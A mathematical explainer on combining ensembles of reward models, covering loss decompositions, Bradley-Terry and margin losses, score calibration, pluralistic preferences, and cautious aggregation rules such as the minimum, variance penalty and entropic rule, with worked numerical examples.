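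When Wood and colleagues added decision trees to an ensemble that predicted Californian house prices, the trees' average bias and variance stayed constant, and growing diversity accounted for the entire improvement. When they compared networks of 20 and 100 hidden units on handwritten digits, the ensembles of small networks were more diverse, but the ensembles of large networks had lower loss because their members were better. Diversity also predicted well how much an ensemble reduced classification errors, as long as only the number of members changed (R² above 0.99 for trees on the digits). When they kept the number of trees at ten and varied their depth, R² fell to about 0.59.

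Because the terms are linked in this way, training can raise the ambiguity without reducing the ensemble's error. For example, three members might give scores of 0, 2 and 4 to a response whose true quality is 1. If training moves the first score down by 10 and the third up by 10, the scores become −10, 2 and 14. The mean is still 2, and the ensemble's squared error is still 1. The ambiguity, which people often read as a sign of quality, has risen from 2.67 to 96, and the average member's loss has risen by exactly as much, from 3.67 to 97.

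Jeffares and colleagues found neural networks doing this when they trained all members together to minimize the ensemble's loss. The members learned offsetting biases, which the researchers call learner collusion, and the apparent diversity did not carry over to new data. On the image benchmark ImageNet, independent training produced more accurate ensembles than joint training for all eight architectures tested. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.1% accuracy when they were trained separately and 62.7% when they were trained jointly. For five SqueezeNet networks, the figures were 56.3% and 42.7%.

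In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, Suteu and Şerban (2026) use a single parameter to adjust an ensemble's diversity. The members share one network and differ only in how strongly they weight its features, and the parameter controls how far apart these weights are. On an image classification task, changing the parameter traded accuracy against calibration (how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies), so the right amount of disagreement depended on what the user wanted from the ensemble.

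### Are there any other losses?

Heskes studied losses that are continuous, never negative, and zero only when the prediction equals the truth. Among these, only Bregman divergences, up to an invertible change of variable, have a "clean" decomposition into noise, bias and variance, in which the variance doesn't depend on the truth. One loss that needs the change of variable is (ln q − ln r)² for positive q and r. It is squared error after taking logs, and its centroid combiner is the geometric mean.

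The reason lies in the general form that Heskes derives. Every loss with a clean decomposition is a product of a function of the truth q and a function of the prediction r, plus a term in q alone and a term in r alone. (For numbers with several components, the product is a sum of such products.) Squared error, for example, is −2qr + q² + r². When we subtract the ensemble's loss from the average member's, the term in q alone cancels. q then appears only in the product, where its function is multiplied by the difference between the average of the members' values for the function of r and its value for the combined prediction. The right combination rule makes this difference zero, which removes q. If q and r interact in a more complicated way, no rule can remove q for every possible truth. To prove this, Heskes shifts the predictions slightly while keeping their centre fixed, and shows that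 the decomposition can hold under all such shifts only if the loss has this form.

It follows that squared error is the only symmetric loss of this kind, again up to a change of variable. Squared error breaks the triangle inequality, since the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4 while the two steps through 1 add up to 2. So no loss that is a true distance, such as absolute error, has a clean decomposition. The Huber loss doesn't have one either, because it is symmetric but isn't squared error under any change of variable.

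Under absolute error, the arithmetic mean of the members' predictions never does worse than the average member, because the loss is convex. But disagreement does not measure the gain exactly. Suppose three members predict 0, 0 and 5. The centroid combiner for this loss is their median, 0, which is the closest point to them in absolute distance. If the truth is 5, the median's loss is 5 and the members' average loss is 3.33, so the median does worse by 1.67. If the truth is 0, the median's loss is 0 and the members' average loss is 1.67, so the median does better by 1.67. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so absolute error has no exact identity. Itakura-Saito loss has one, but it does not guarantee that the arithmetic mean will do at least as well as the average member.

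Heskes also lists the 0-1 loss as excluded. This loss isn't continuous because it jumps from 0 to 1, but Wood and colleagues prove its exclusion directly. Suppose 60% of the members choose answer A and the rest choose B. If the ensemble returns A, its gain over the average member is 0.4 when A is right and −0.4 when B is right. If it returns B, the gain is −0.6 when A is right and 0.6 when B is right. In both cases, the gain depends on which answer is right. In a two-way vote, the minority's dissent reduces the error when the majority is right and increases it when the majority is wrong.

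Relaxing Heskes's conditions adds a few cases. The loss may also be zero at a mirror image of the truth, such as −q, with little change to the result. The prediction may also contain more than the observation. For example, some networks predict both a mean and a variance when each observation is a single number. Their log loss still splits into a bias and a variance for each observation, although the loss can be negative and Heskes sees no obvious way to separate out the noise. But constraints can remove a decomposition. A family of losses between the KL divergence and its reverse decomposes cleanly for arbitrary numbers between 0 and 1, but not for probabilities that must add up to 1.

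Heskes also notes that the losses that qualify, Bregman divergences, are sensitive to outliers, and that this sensitivity seems inseparable from the clean decomposition. Someone who chooses a robust loss to keep one wildly wrong reward model from dominating the evaluation therefore loses the exact link between disagreement and gain.

Margin losses, which depend on the product of a score and a label of −1 or 1, do not meet the original conditions because the label and the score are different kinds of number. Earlier work that Heskes cites uses a symmetry in their gradients to rewrite some of them as Bregman divergences. These decompose cleanly, and he suggests that margin losses that cannot be rewritten as Bregman divergences do not.

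## What does the guarantee say about models trained on pairwise preferences?

A test of a reward model on held-out comparisons needs only one number per pair, the lead d, which is the better response's score minus the worse one's. A negative lead means the model ranks the pair wrongly. The Bradley-Terry log loss depends on the scores only through this lead:

L(d) = ln(1 + exp(−d)).

The log loss is a convex function of the lead, the difference between the two responses' scores, because its second derivative, p(1 − p), is always positive. Here p is the probability the model gives to the better response winning. The lead between two mean scores is the mean of the members' leads, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging the scores gives a log loss no higher than the members' average on every pair, whichever response the annotator chose.

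### The size of the gain

The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that the first beats the second. Averaging the members' scores therefore combines their win probabilities by a normalised geometric mean, which is the centroid combiner for KL divergence. So the exact identity holds, and the ensemble's loss is lower than its members' average loss by the average KL divergence from the ensemble's win probability to each member's.

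*Beyond Interaction Capacity*, a paper on predicting clicks, contains a short proof (2026) that needs no Bregman divergences. Let z be the lead of response A over response B, and let y be 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if not. The log loss is then ln(1 + exp(z)) − yz. The annotator's choice appears only in yz, which is a straight line in z, so it cancels when we subtract the ensemble's loss from the members' average. What remains is

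gain = average of ln(1 + exp(z_i)) − ln(1 + exp(z̄)).

The proof covers the exact mean of the members' scores, but not a single model made by averaging the members' weights or a student model that approximates the ensemble.

Suppose three ensemble members give the better response leads of +1, +1 and −5. Their losses are 0.31, 0.31 and 5.01, an average of 1.88. The mean lead is −1, with a loss of 1.31, which is 0.56 lower than the members' average before rounding. The KL divergences of the ensemble's win probability (0.269) from the members' probabilities (0.731, 0.731 and 0.007) are 0.462, 0.462 and 0.769, which also average 0.56.

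This measure of disagreement shrinks toward zero when the members are all confident in the same direction. If they put the worse response ahead by 5, 7 and 9 points, their average loss is about 7, and the ensemble's loss is only 0.0017 lower. Leads of −2, 0 and 2 have the same variance, but averaging them lowers the loss by 0.29. Under squared error, the reduction would be 2.67 in both cases. So when optimization finds a response that every member badly overrates, averaging barely reduces the log loss, and the KL term is nearly zero, which makes it little use as a warning.

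### Why the ensemble can still rank the pair wrongly

In the example with leads of +1, +1 and −5, two of the three members rank the pair correctly, but the ensemble's lead is −1, so it ranks the pair wrongly. Its ranking error is 1, compared with an average of 1/3 for the members, even though its log loss is lower than their average. Averaging probabilities can cause the same failure, as an earlier example showed. But leads, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so one sufficiently confident member can outweigh any number of moderate ones. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so the lower log loss does not help it here.

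*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small squared error on individual scores limits both the pairwise misordering error and the Bradley-Terry loss. The limit on misordering holds because a model can reverse a pair only if its estimate of the better response's lead is off by at least the true lead, g. The probability of a reversal is therefore at most the expected squared error of that estimate divided by g². Averaging the members' scores lowers this bound relative to the average member's, but the error rate can still rise. With a true lead of 1, the three members' squared errors average 12 and the ensemble's is 4, so both bounds are above 1 and don't constrain the probability of a reversal.

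A majority vote would get this pair right, but voting has no average-member guarantee either.

### Other losses on the lead

Margin losses are functions of the lead, d, that penalize rankings that are wrong or only narrowly right. Wood, Mu and Brown (2022), in *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses*, worked out which of them have an exact identity when the ensemble averages scores. Smooth, strictly convex losses have one if the slope at d plus the slope at −d is the same for every d. Any such loss is a symmetric function of d plus a linear function. Swapping the better and worse responses leaves the symmetric part unchanged, and the linear part cancels when the ensemble's loss is subtracted from its members' average loss, so the gain from averaging doesn't depend on which response is better.

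The table applies seven losses to the same three ensemble members, for which A's score minus B's is +1, +1 and −5. If B is the better response, the differences are taken as B's score minus A's and become −1, −1 and +5.

| Loss | Formula | Gain if A is better | Gain if B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry log loss | ln(1 + exp(−d)) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Squared margin loss | (1 − d)² | 8 | 8 |
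| Exponential loss | exp(−d) | 47.0 | 1.45 |
| Hinge loss | 1 − d if d < 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Log loss with a margin of 1 | ln(1 + exp(1 − d)) | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| Brier score | (1 − p)² | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ranking error | 1 if d < 0, otherwise 0 | −0.67 | 0.67 |

The first five losses are convex, so their gains are never negative. Only the first two satisfy the slope condition. The hinge loss is linear for leads below 1, and none of the three leads exceeds 1 when A is better, so averaging produces no gain. Wood, Mu and Brown note that a suitable nonlinear combination rule can restore an exact identity for some losses that fail the condition.

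This affects variants of the Bradley-Terry loss that developers use. Some annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways of using those ratings. One subtracts the strength of the preference, as a margin, from the preferred response's lead before computing the log loss, and the other multiplies the log loss by the strength. When a model puts the worse response ahead by 3 points on a preference of strength 3, the ordinary loss is 3.05, the margin version 6.00 and the scaled version 9.15. Both variants are convex and keep the guarantee. Scaling also keeps the exact identity, since it multiplies every term by the same number, but the margin breaks it, as the fifth row shows.

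Finding which loss trains the best ensemble requires experiments. *Intent-aware Ranking Ensemble for Personalized Recommendation* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trained the same ranking ensemble with squared error, a pairwise loss with the same form as Bradley-Terry, and a loss on whole lists. Squared error did best on online shopping data with four levels of relevance. The pairwise and list losses did better on data from a local services app, where the lists were shorter and had fewer positive items. Li and colleagues suggest that ranking with many relevance levels is close to predicting ratings, which suits squared error.

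### Averaging scores or probabilities

The Brier score fails in the table because it is convex in the lead only where the model gives the better response a win probability above 1/3. An undecided model with a lead of 0 and a confidently wrong model with a lead of −10 have Brier scores of 0.25 and almost exactly 1, an average of 0.625. Averaging their leads gives a confidently wrong ensemble with a lead of −5 and a Brier score of 0.987.

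Averaging the win probabilities restores the guarantee, because the Brier score is a squared error on probabilities. The two probabilities are 0.5 and nearly 0, so their average is about 0.25 and the Brier score is about 0.56. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) also pairs this kind of score with averaged probabilities.

Under log loss, the guarantee holds for both arithmetic and geometric averages. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies power means, a family that runs from the minimum through the harmonic (order −1), geometric (order 0) and arithmetic (order 1) means to the maximum, with the results rescaled to add up to 1. The log-loss guarantee holds for orders from 0 to 1 and fails outside that range. Within it, the power mean of the probabilities for any outcome is at least their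 geometric mean, whose log loss before rescaling equals the members' average. The power means for all outcomes add up to at most 1, so rescaling never lowers them. Orders below 0 fail where the members disagree strongly. For example, if two members give the better response win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, their average log loss is 2.65. The rescaled harmonic mean is 0.029, and its loss of 3.55 is above that average. The rescaled geometric mean has a loss of 2.39, and the arithmetic mean 1.37.

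The guarantee doesn't establish which of the two standard methods is better, averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes a case where averaging log-odds is exactly right. Two models have independent evidence that each justifies odds of 4 to 1, but both are overconfident and report 16 to 1. Averaging their log-odds gives 16 to 1, which is what the combined evidence justifies. Reward models trained on the same comparisons don't have independent evidence, so this argument supports averaging their scores only weakly. Some experimental support comes from another field. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) tested ensembles whose members each use one type of input. On the CREMA-D dataset, averaging log-odds gave the highest accuracy at every ensemble size from 2 to 8, and averaging probabilities gave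 the lowest. Calibrating the members first closed part of the gap.

Averaging probabilities can also leave no best response when there are more than two to choose from. Suppose three members score responses A, B and C as (8, 4, 0), (0, 8, 4) and (4, 0, 8). Their average probabilities favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each at 65%. Mean scores can't form a cycle like this, and here all three responses tie with a mean of 4.

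### Scores without a common zero

The training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so each ensemble member can add its own constant to all its scores for a given prompt. These constants don't affect which response the mean rule picks, but in an earlier example they changed the minimum rule's pick.

The median has the same weakness. Suppose three members all score response B at 0 and score response A at 3, −1 and −1. B has the higher median, so the rule picks B. Now add 0, 10 and −10 to the respective members' scores. B's scores become 0, 10 and −10, and A's become 3, 9 and −11. The median is now 0 for B and 3 for A, so the rule picks A. Once the constants are further apart than the scores, the median returns the score of the member with the middle constant, and the minimum returns the score of the member with the lowest constant. Either way, the developer has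 trained several models but is using only one, and which one depends on an accident of training.

Weights that vary between responses cause a similar problem, even with averaging. Suppose one member scores two responses 1 and 0, and another scores them 11 and 10. Both put the first ahead by 1 point. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for the first response but 0.4 and 0.6 for the second, the combined scores are 5 and 6, and the ensemble reverses a ranking its members agree on. Li and colleagues prove a bound for such weights, with an extra term that grows with the difference between the weights and with the size of the scores. They argue that this term can be arbitrarily small because only the order of the scores matters. But log loss depends on the differences between scores, so shrinking the scores also changes the loss.

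To give the members a common zero, Eisenstein and colleagues add this term to the training loss for each pair:

η · (r(A) + r(B))², with η small and positive.

Ensemble members trained this way should have roughly the same zero point on familiar prompts, but their zero points may differ on unfamiliar ones. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need the extra term.

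Another option is to measure each member's scores relative to the same reference response. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtract the reference's score, convert the result to the log probability of beating the reference, and add these logs across reward models. Their reference is a stock refusal for harmlessness, while for helpfulness they use an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores for 64 sampled responses. They designed the method to combine different qualities, and if the judgments are independent, the sum is the log probability that the response is good in every respect.

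Independence is a poor assumption for members of an ensemble, since they judge the same quality, but the transformation can also be interpreted as a penalty on their disagreement, with the KL term in place of the variance. Suppose a response has leads of +1, +1 and −5 over the reference. Its average log probability is −1.88, the negative of the members' average log loss in the earlier example. A response with three leads of −1 gets −1.31. Both have a mean lead of −1, so the mean rule ties them, but the average log probability is higher for the second response, on which the members agree. The difference is exactly the 0.56 that measured the members' disagreement in the earlier example.

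### Scores on different scales

The Bradley-Terry formula in principle fixes the scale of the scores, since a lead of 2 always means a win probability of 88%, but one ensemble member may be more overconfident than another. Multiplying all of a member's scores by 5 doesn't change how it ranks any pair, but it gives that member five times the influence on the mean.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing each member's scores by a constant fitted on held-out comparisons. If the third member in the earlier example is overconfident by a factor of 5, its lead of −5 becomes −1. The mean lead is then +0.33, and the ensemble ranks the pair correctly. Calibration can therefore correct a ranking that the guarantee did not protect, if the member is overconfident in general and not just on this pair.

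Developers often normalise the scores instead, which needs no labels. *DARC* (2026) subtracts each reward model's mean score over the candidate responses to a prompt and divides by the standard deviation, which removes differences in zero point and scale between the models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same over each training batch, so that no reward dominates merely because its numbers are larger. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) lists the weaknesses of the usual methods: replacing scores with ranks discards the size of the differences between them, rescaling to between 0 and 1 is sensitive to outliers, and means and standard deviations computed in advance may not suit new data.

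Normalising within a prompt can also magnify noise. A member that scores the candidates almost equally has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges differences that may be noise. The average-member guarantee then compares the ensemble with the rescaled members, whose log loss may be higher or lower than that of the originals. Fitting a temperature instead can't raise a member's log loss on the data used to fit it, because leaving the scores unchanged is one of the options.

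### When people want different things

So far, a disagreement between ensemble members has meant that at least one of them is wrong. Annotators can also disagree because they want different things, and members that differ only by seed may not reflect that disagreement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the low-income minority badly needs the information.

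Suppose 80% of users value other content 1 point more than the grant information, and 20% value the grant information 10 points more. On average, users then value the grant information 1.2 points more. But other content wins 80% of comparisons, so a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss scores it ln 4, or 1.39 points, higher. With enough data, every ensemble member learns this same lead, and neither the KL term nor the variance reveals the conflict.

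Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to the alternatives. Least-squares regression on people's ratings would instead recover the average value. In this example, the choice of training loss reverses the ranking, and no rule for combining the ensemble's scores can undo that afterwards. As an alternative, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. On data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness, this model detected where the two conflicted.

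*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two responses can't identify the different types of annotator, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore aim only for the share of ensemble members that prefer one response to the other to match the share of annotators who do. Finding an ensemble that matches perfectly is computationally hard, but they prove that one with an average squared error of ε exists with a number of members proportional to 1/ε.

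The guarantee still holds mathematically for these ensembles. If 70% of annotators prefer A, a single model that always picks A misses the true share by 0.3, a squared error of 0.09. In an ensemble of ten, seven members might pick A and three B. Their squared errors average 0.21, while the ensemble's is 0. Disagreement again equals the gain, but here it accurately describes the annotators. Halpern and colleagues train a separate policy on each member to preserve these differences, which averaging the scores would erase. The minimum rule would also behave differently with such an ensemble, favouring the responses that the least satisfied group finds acceptable, whether or not anyone had made a mistake.

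## Do cautious ways of combining rewards keep the guarantee?

Averaging scores keeps the average-member guarantee under squared error and under the Bradley-Terry log loss. Many developers prefer a more cautious rule, which scores a response below the members' mean when the members disagree about it. The minimum rule, the entropic rule and the penalties on variance and standard deviation all do this, and each can do worse than the average member under either loss. This depends largely on whether the mean was already too high, which developers can't tell from the scores alone.

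### How far below the mean is too far?

Each of these rules gives a response the score r̄ − c, where c is zero or more. Let b = r̄ − q be the amount by which the mean overestimates the response (negative if it underestimates), and let s be the standard deviation of the members' scores. The ensemble's squared error is then (b − c)². By the identity for squared error, the average member's is b² + s². The guarantee therefore holds when

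(b − c)² ≤ b² + s².

Taking square roots, c must lie between b − √(b² + s²) and b + √(b² + s²). The lower limit is never above zero, so for a cautious rule only the upper one matters:

c ≤ b + √(b² + s²).

If the mean is exactly right, b is zero and the limit is s, so a rule can subtract at most one standard deviation without breaking the guarantee. If the mean is too high, the limit is more than 2b, so a rule can turn the overestimate into an equally large underestimate and still keep the guarantee. If the mean is too low, the limit is below s and shrinks towards zero as the underestimate grows. So for any fixed c above zero, the guarantee fails when the true quality is high enough.

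The gain over the average member is s² + c(2b − c), which depends on the true quality for every way of combining rewards except the mean, where c is zero.

The table applies the rules to a response that three members score 0, 2 and 4. Each rule does worse than the average member when the response's true quality is above the value in the last column.

| Rule | Score | Squared error if q = 1 | Squared error if q = 4 | Guarantee fails if q is above |
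|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | | 3.67 | 6.67 | |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 4 | never fails |
| Entropic rule (β = 1) | 0.96 | 0.002 | 9.27 | 2.75 |
| Variance penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.11 | 11.1 | 2.33 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.37 | 0.40 | 13.2 | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 16 | 1.67 |

When the true quality is 1, the mean is 1 point too high and the limit on c is 2.91. The minimum rule subtracts 2, so it keeps the guarantee. When the true quality is 4, the mean is 2 points too low and the limit falls to 0.58. Every cautious rule in the table exceeds that limit.

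The mean always beats the average member, so beating the average member is a weak test of a cautious rule. A cautious rule has a lower squared error than the mean only if the mean overestimates the response by more than half of what the rule subtracts (0 < c < 2b). At q = 1, the minimum rule has the same squared error as the mean, because it replaces an overestimate of 1 with an underestimate of 1.

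Suppose the errors of five ensemble members are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean b and standard deviation σ. The lowest of the five is on average 1.16σ below b, with a variance of 0.45σ², so the expected squared error of the minimum rule is (b − 1.16σ)² + 0.45σ². With b = 0 this is 1.80σ², compared with σ² for a single member and 0.20σ² for the mean. By this measure, the minimum rule is more accurate than a single member when b exceeds 0.34σ, and more accurate than the mean when b exceeds 0.69σ. Cautious rules therefore help only if the members share a fairly large upward bias. Selecting responses for high scores tends to create such a bias, which is the main reason to consider these rules.

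The variance penalty subtracts λs², so with an unbiased mean it stays within the limit as long as the standard deviation s is at most 1/λ. With λ = 0.5, the maximum is 2 points. Doubling the scale of the scores without halving λ can remove the guarantee for responses where it held before.

No rule of this kind corrects an error that all members share exactly, because s is then zero and every rule in the table returns the mean. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) states the same limitation for its system, which ranks sets of items to show users and scores each set by an ensemble's mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

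Absolute error leaves even less room for caution. When every member underestimates a response, the mean's absolute error equals the members' average absolute error, so a cautious rule that scores the response c below the mean has an error exactly c larger than that average.

### Log loss

Suppose one member scores the better of two responses 10 and the worse one 4, while another scores them 0 and 5. The better response leads by 6 under the first member and trails by 5 under the second, so their log losses are 0.002 and 5.01, which average 2.50. The minimum rule takes the lower score for each response, which gives the better one 0 and the worse one 4. The resulting loss is 4.02, higher than the members' average, so the guarantee fails. The mean scores are 5 and 4.5, which rank the pair correctly with a loss of 0.47.

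The minimum rule took the better response's score from the second member and the worse response's score from the first. Even when it mixes members like this, its lead always falls between the lowest and highest of the members' leads. The member with the lowest score for the better response scores the worse response at least as high as the ensemble does, so its lead is no higher than the ensemble's. Likewise, the member with the lowest score for the worse response has a lead at least as high as the ensemble's. Because the ensemble's lead is never below the lowest of the members' leads, its log loss never exceeds the worst member's.

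The variance penalty has no such limit. In the example, the members' scores for the better response have a variance of 25, so with λ = 0.5 its combined score is 5 − 12.5 = −7.5. The worse response's combined score is 4.5 − 0.125, or about 4.4. The better response therefore scores about 11.9 lower than the worse one, which gives a log loss of about 11.9, more than twice that of the worst member.

All of these rules need members with a common zero. Earlier examples showed this for the minimum and the median, and it is also true of the variance penalty. Suppose one member scores response A at 0 and response B at 2, while another scores A at 2 and B at 0. The responses tie under the variance penalty. Adding 10 to all of the first member's scores gives 10 and 2 for A and 12 and 0 for B. The means are still equal, but the variances are now 16 for A and 36 for B, so A ranks higher.

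*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the scores a common zero before applying the minimum rule. In direct preference optimization, developers train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the log of the ratio between a response's new and original probabilities serves as the score. The method trains several such policies and subtracts from each policy's scores their average over recorded responses to the same prompt, which come from a separate part of the data. It then takes the lowest of the adjusted scores.

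### Counting only overestimates

Coste and colleagues defend the minimum rule by arguing that if at least one ensemble member doesn't overestimate a response, the lowest score isn't too high either, so the policy can't exploit the other members' mistakes. This argument doesn't involve squared error or log loss, but we can express it as a one-sided loss that equals r − q if the score is too high and zero otherwise.

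Under this loss, every rule that scores at or below the mean keeps the guarantee. Because the loss is convex, the mean's loss is at most the members' average loss. The loss also never rises when the score falls, so scoring below the mean can't increase it. The minimum rule does best because its loss on each response equals the lowest loss of any member. If the members score a response 0, 2 and 4 and its true quality is 1, their losses are 0, 1 and 3. The members' average loss is 1.33, the mean's loss is 1 and the minimum's is 0.

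But a rule that gives every response a score of −1,000 also has zero loss, and it is useless for choosing between responses. A one-sided loss can measure whether a rule avoids overestimates, but not whether its scores are informative.

If a rule never overestimates quality, the response it selects is at least as good as its score. This guarantee is more useful when the score is higher. Suppose an excellent response with a true quality of 5 gets a 5 from four ensemble members and a mistaken 0 from the fifth, while all five correctly give a mediocre response a 1. The minimum rule overestimates neither response and selects the mediocre one, which has the guaranteed quality of 1 but is 4 points worse than the excellent response.

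### An adversary who pays for pessimism

The entropic rule has a parameter, β, that sets where it falls between the mean, which ignores disagreement, and the minimum rule, which gives disagreement as much weight as possible. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) derive the entropic rule from a game against an imaginary adversary, then obtain the other common rules from it.

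The adversary chooses weights w_i for the members, which add up to 1, and wants the weighted average score to be as low as possible. Moving away from equal weights has a price, β times the KL divergence from equal weights to the chosen ones. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

lowest value of Σ w_i r_i + β Σ w_i ln(m w_i).

The best weights are proportional to exp(−r_i/β), so low-scoring members count for more. Let C be the average of exp(−r_i/β). The best weights then satisfy ln(m w_i) = −r_i/β − ln C. Substituting this into the total cancels the r_i terms and leaves −β ln C, which is the entropic rule. Any other weights give a larger total, by exactly β times their KL divergence from the best weights.

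With scores of 0, 2 and 4 and β = 1, the adversary's best weights are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. They lower the average score from 2 to 0.30 and add a penalty of 0.66, which gives the total of 0.96 in the table above. A very large β keeps the weights nearly equal, so the total approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum rule.

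Between these limits, Hahami and colleagues expand the formula as a series:

score = r̄ − s²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …,

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). This is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, and otherwise a good approximation when β is large compared with the spread of the scores. For 0, 2 and 4 with β = 10, both formulas give 1.87. With β = 0.5 the entropic rule gives 0.54, while the variance penalty gives −0.67, which is below every member's score. No weighting of the members could produce that number. For these scores it happens whenever β is below s²/(2(r̄ − lowest score)) = 0.67, or λ above 0.75.

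Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles. They point out that with five members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are worse. The direct formula also tends to give too high a value in a small sample, because a few members may miss the low end of the distribution. At small β, a single low outlier dominates the result.

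Hahami and colleagues also offer a default for λ. The adversary's β and the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy (τ in the earlier formula) serve different purposes, but they set the two equal for simplicity, which fixes λ at 1/(2τ). This default is far from the values developers have used. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty of 0.01 in most of their main runs. With that penalty, the formula gives λ = 50, and a response with scores of 0, 2 and 4 would get −131. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances, but they report no experiments, and a factor of 500 is a lot to attribute to calibration. It seems safer to choose β separately from τ.

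*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) traces the adversary to 2001 work by Hansen and Sargent on economic decisions by people who distrust their own model, and says that it is now widely used in macroeconomics and finance. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) explains that, by a result of Strzalecki, KL divergence is the only penalty on the adversary that satisfies the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two options have the same outcomes in some cases, the choice between them should depend only on the other cases.

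For an ensemble, this means that a member that scores two responses equally shouldn't affect which one wins. The variance penalty violates this principle. Suppose two members give response A scores of 0 and 4, both give response B a score of 1, and a third member gives both responses the same score. With λ = 0.5, if that shared score is 0, A gets −0.44 and B gets 0.56, so B wins. If it is 10, A gets −3.78 and B gets −5, so A wins. With either shared score, the entropic rule with β = 1 picks B and the mean picks A.

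The entropic rule also extends to reward models that output a distribution of scores instead of a single number. A developer can apply the rule within each ensemble member and then across the members. If β is the same at both stages, the result equals applying the rule once to the pooled distribution. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* proves, in a general setting, that two such stages reduce to one entropic criterion only when both use the same parameter.

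The adversary is an assumption, though, and the members' scores don't require it. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule. They treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is optimal (after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is zero) and average this probability over the uncertainty about r. The resulting score is β log of the average of exp(r_i/β), which is never below the mean. For member scores of 0, 2 and 4 with β = 1, it is 3.04, as far above the mean as the entropic score is below it. The same ensemble with the same β can therefore give a cautious or an optimistic score, depending on what the developer assumes.

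### Are the members possible truths or predictions?

A similar reversal appears when we ask which loss makes the entropic rule the best choice. The natural candidate is a loss that charges for all errors but more for overestimates. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023) describes one that Varian introduced in 1975, called LINEX because it is roughly linear on one side and exponential on the other. For a score r and true quality q it is

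exp((r − q)/β) − (r − q)/β − 1.

With β = 1, the loss is 49.6 for overestimating a response by 4 points and 3.0 for underestimating it by 4. For small errors, the loss is nearly symmetric and close to the squared error divided by 2β². Statisticians choose the direction of the asymmetry to suit the problem. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) gives the example of predicting flood levels, where underestimates are more dangerous, so the loss should grow exponentially for underestimates instead.

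Suppose we treat each member's score as a possible value of the true quality, all equally likely, and look for the single score x with the lowest expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

average of exp((x − r_i)/β) = 1,

and solving for x gives x = −β log of the average of exp(−r_i/β). This is the entropic rule. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) uses the same formula to predict prices and credits it to a 1986 paper by Zellner. For reward models it gives caution a plain justification. If the truth could be any of the members' scores, and overestimates cost much more than underestimates, it pays to aim low.

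The ambiguity identity gives the members a different role. There they are predictions of one fixed truth, and the centroid combiner returns the point c that, as a truth, would give those predictions the lowest average loss. Under LINEX, c has to satisfy

average of exp((r_i − c)/β) = 1,

so c = β log of the average of exp(r_i/β). This is the optimistic rule. A loss that charges more for overestimates has a centroid combiner that scores above the mean. The reason is that a truth far below some of the predictions would turn them into expensive overestimates, so the point with the lowest average loss lies towards the high predictions.

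Reinforcement learning researchers use this effect on purpose. *Extreme Q-Learning* (2023) fits a value to samples with a loss of this form and notes that the loss resembles LINEX. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) writes out the solution, which is the same optimistic formula. In this setting, the samples are the values of different actions, and the aim is a smooth version of their maximum.

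If two ensemble members score a response −1 and 1, then with β = 1 the entropic rule gives −0.43, the mean gives 0 and the optimistic rule gives 0.43. The table shows each rule's LINEX loss for three possible values of the true reward.

| True quality | Average member | Entropic rule | Mean | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 26.99 | 9.45 | 16.09 | 26.56 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.11 |
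| 3 | 2.08 | 2.47 | 2.05 | 1.64 |

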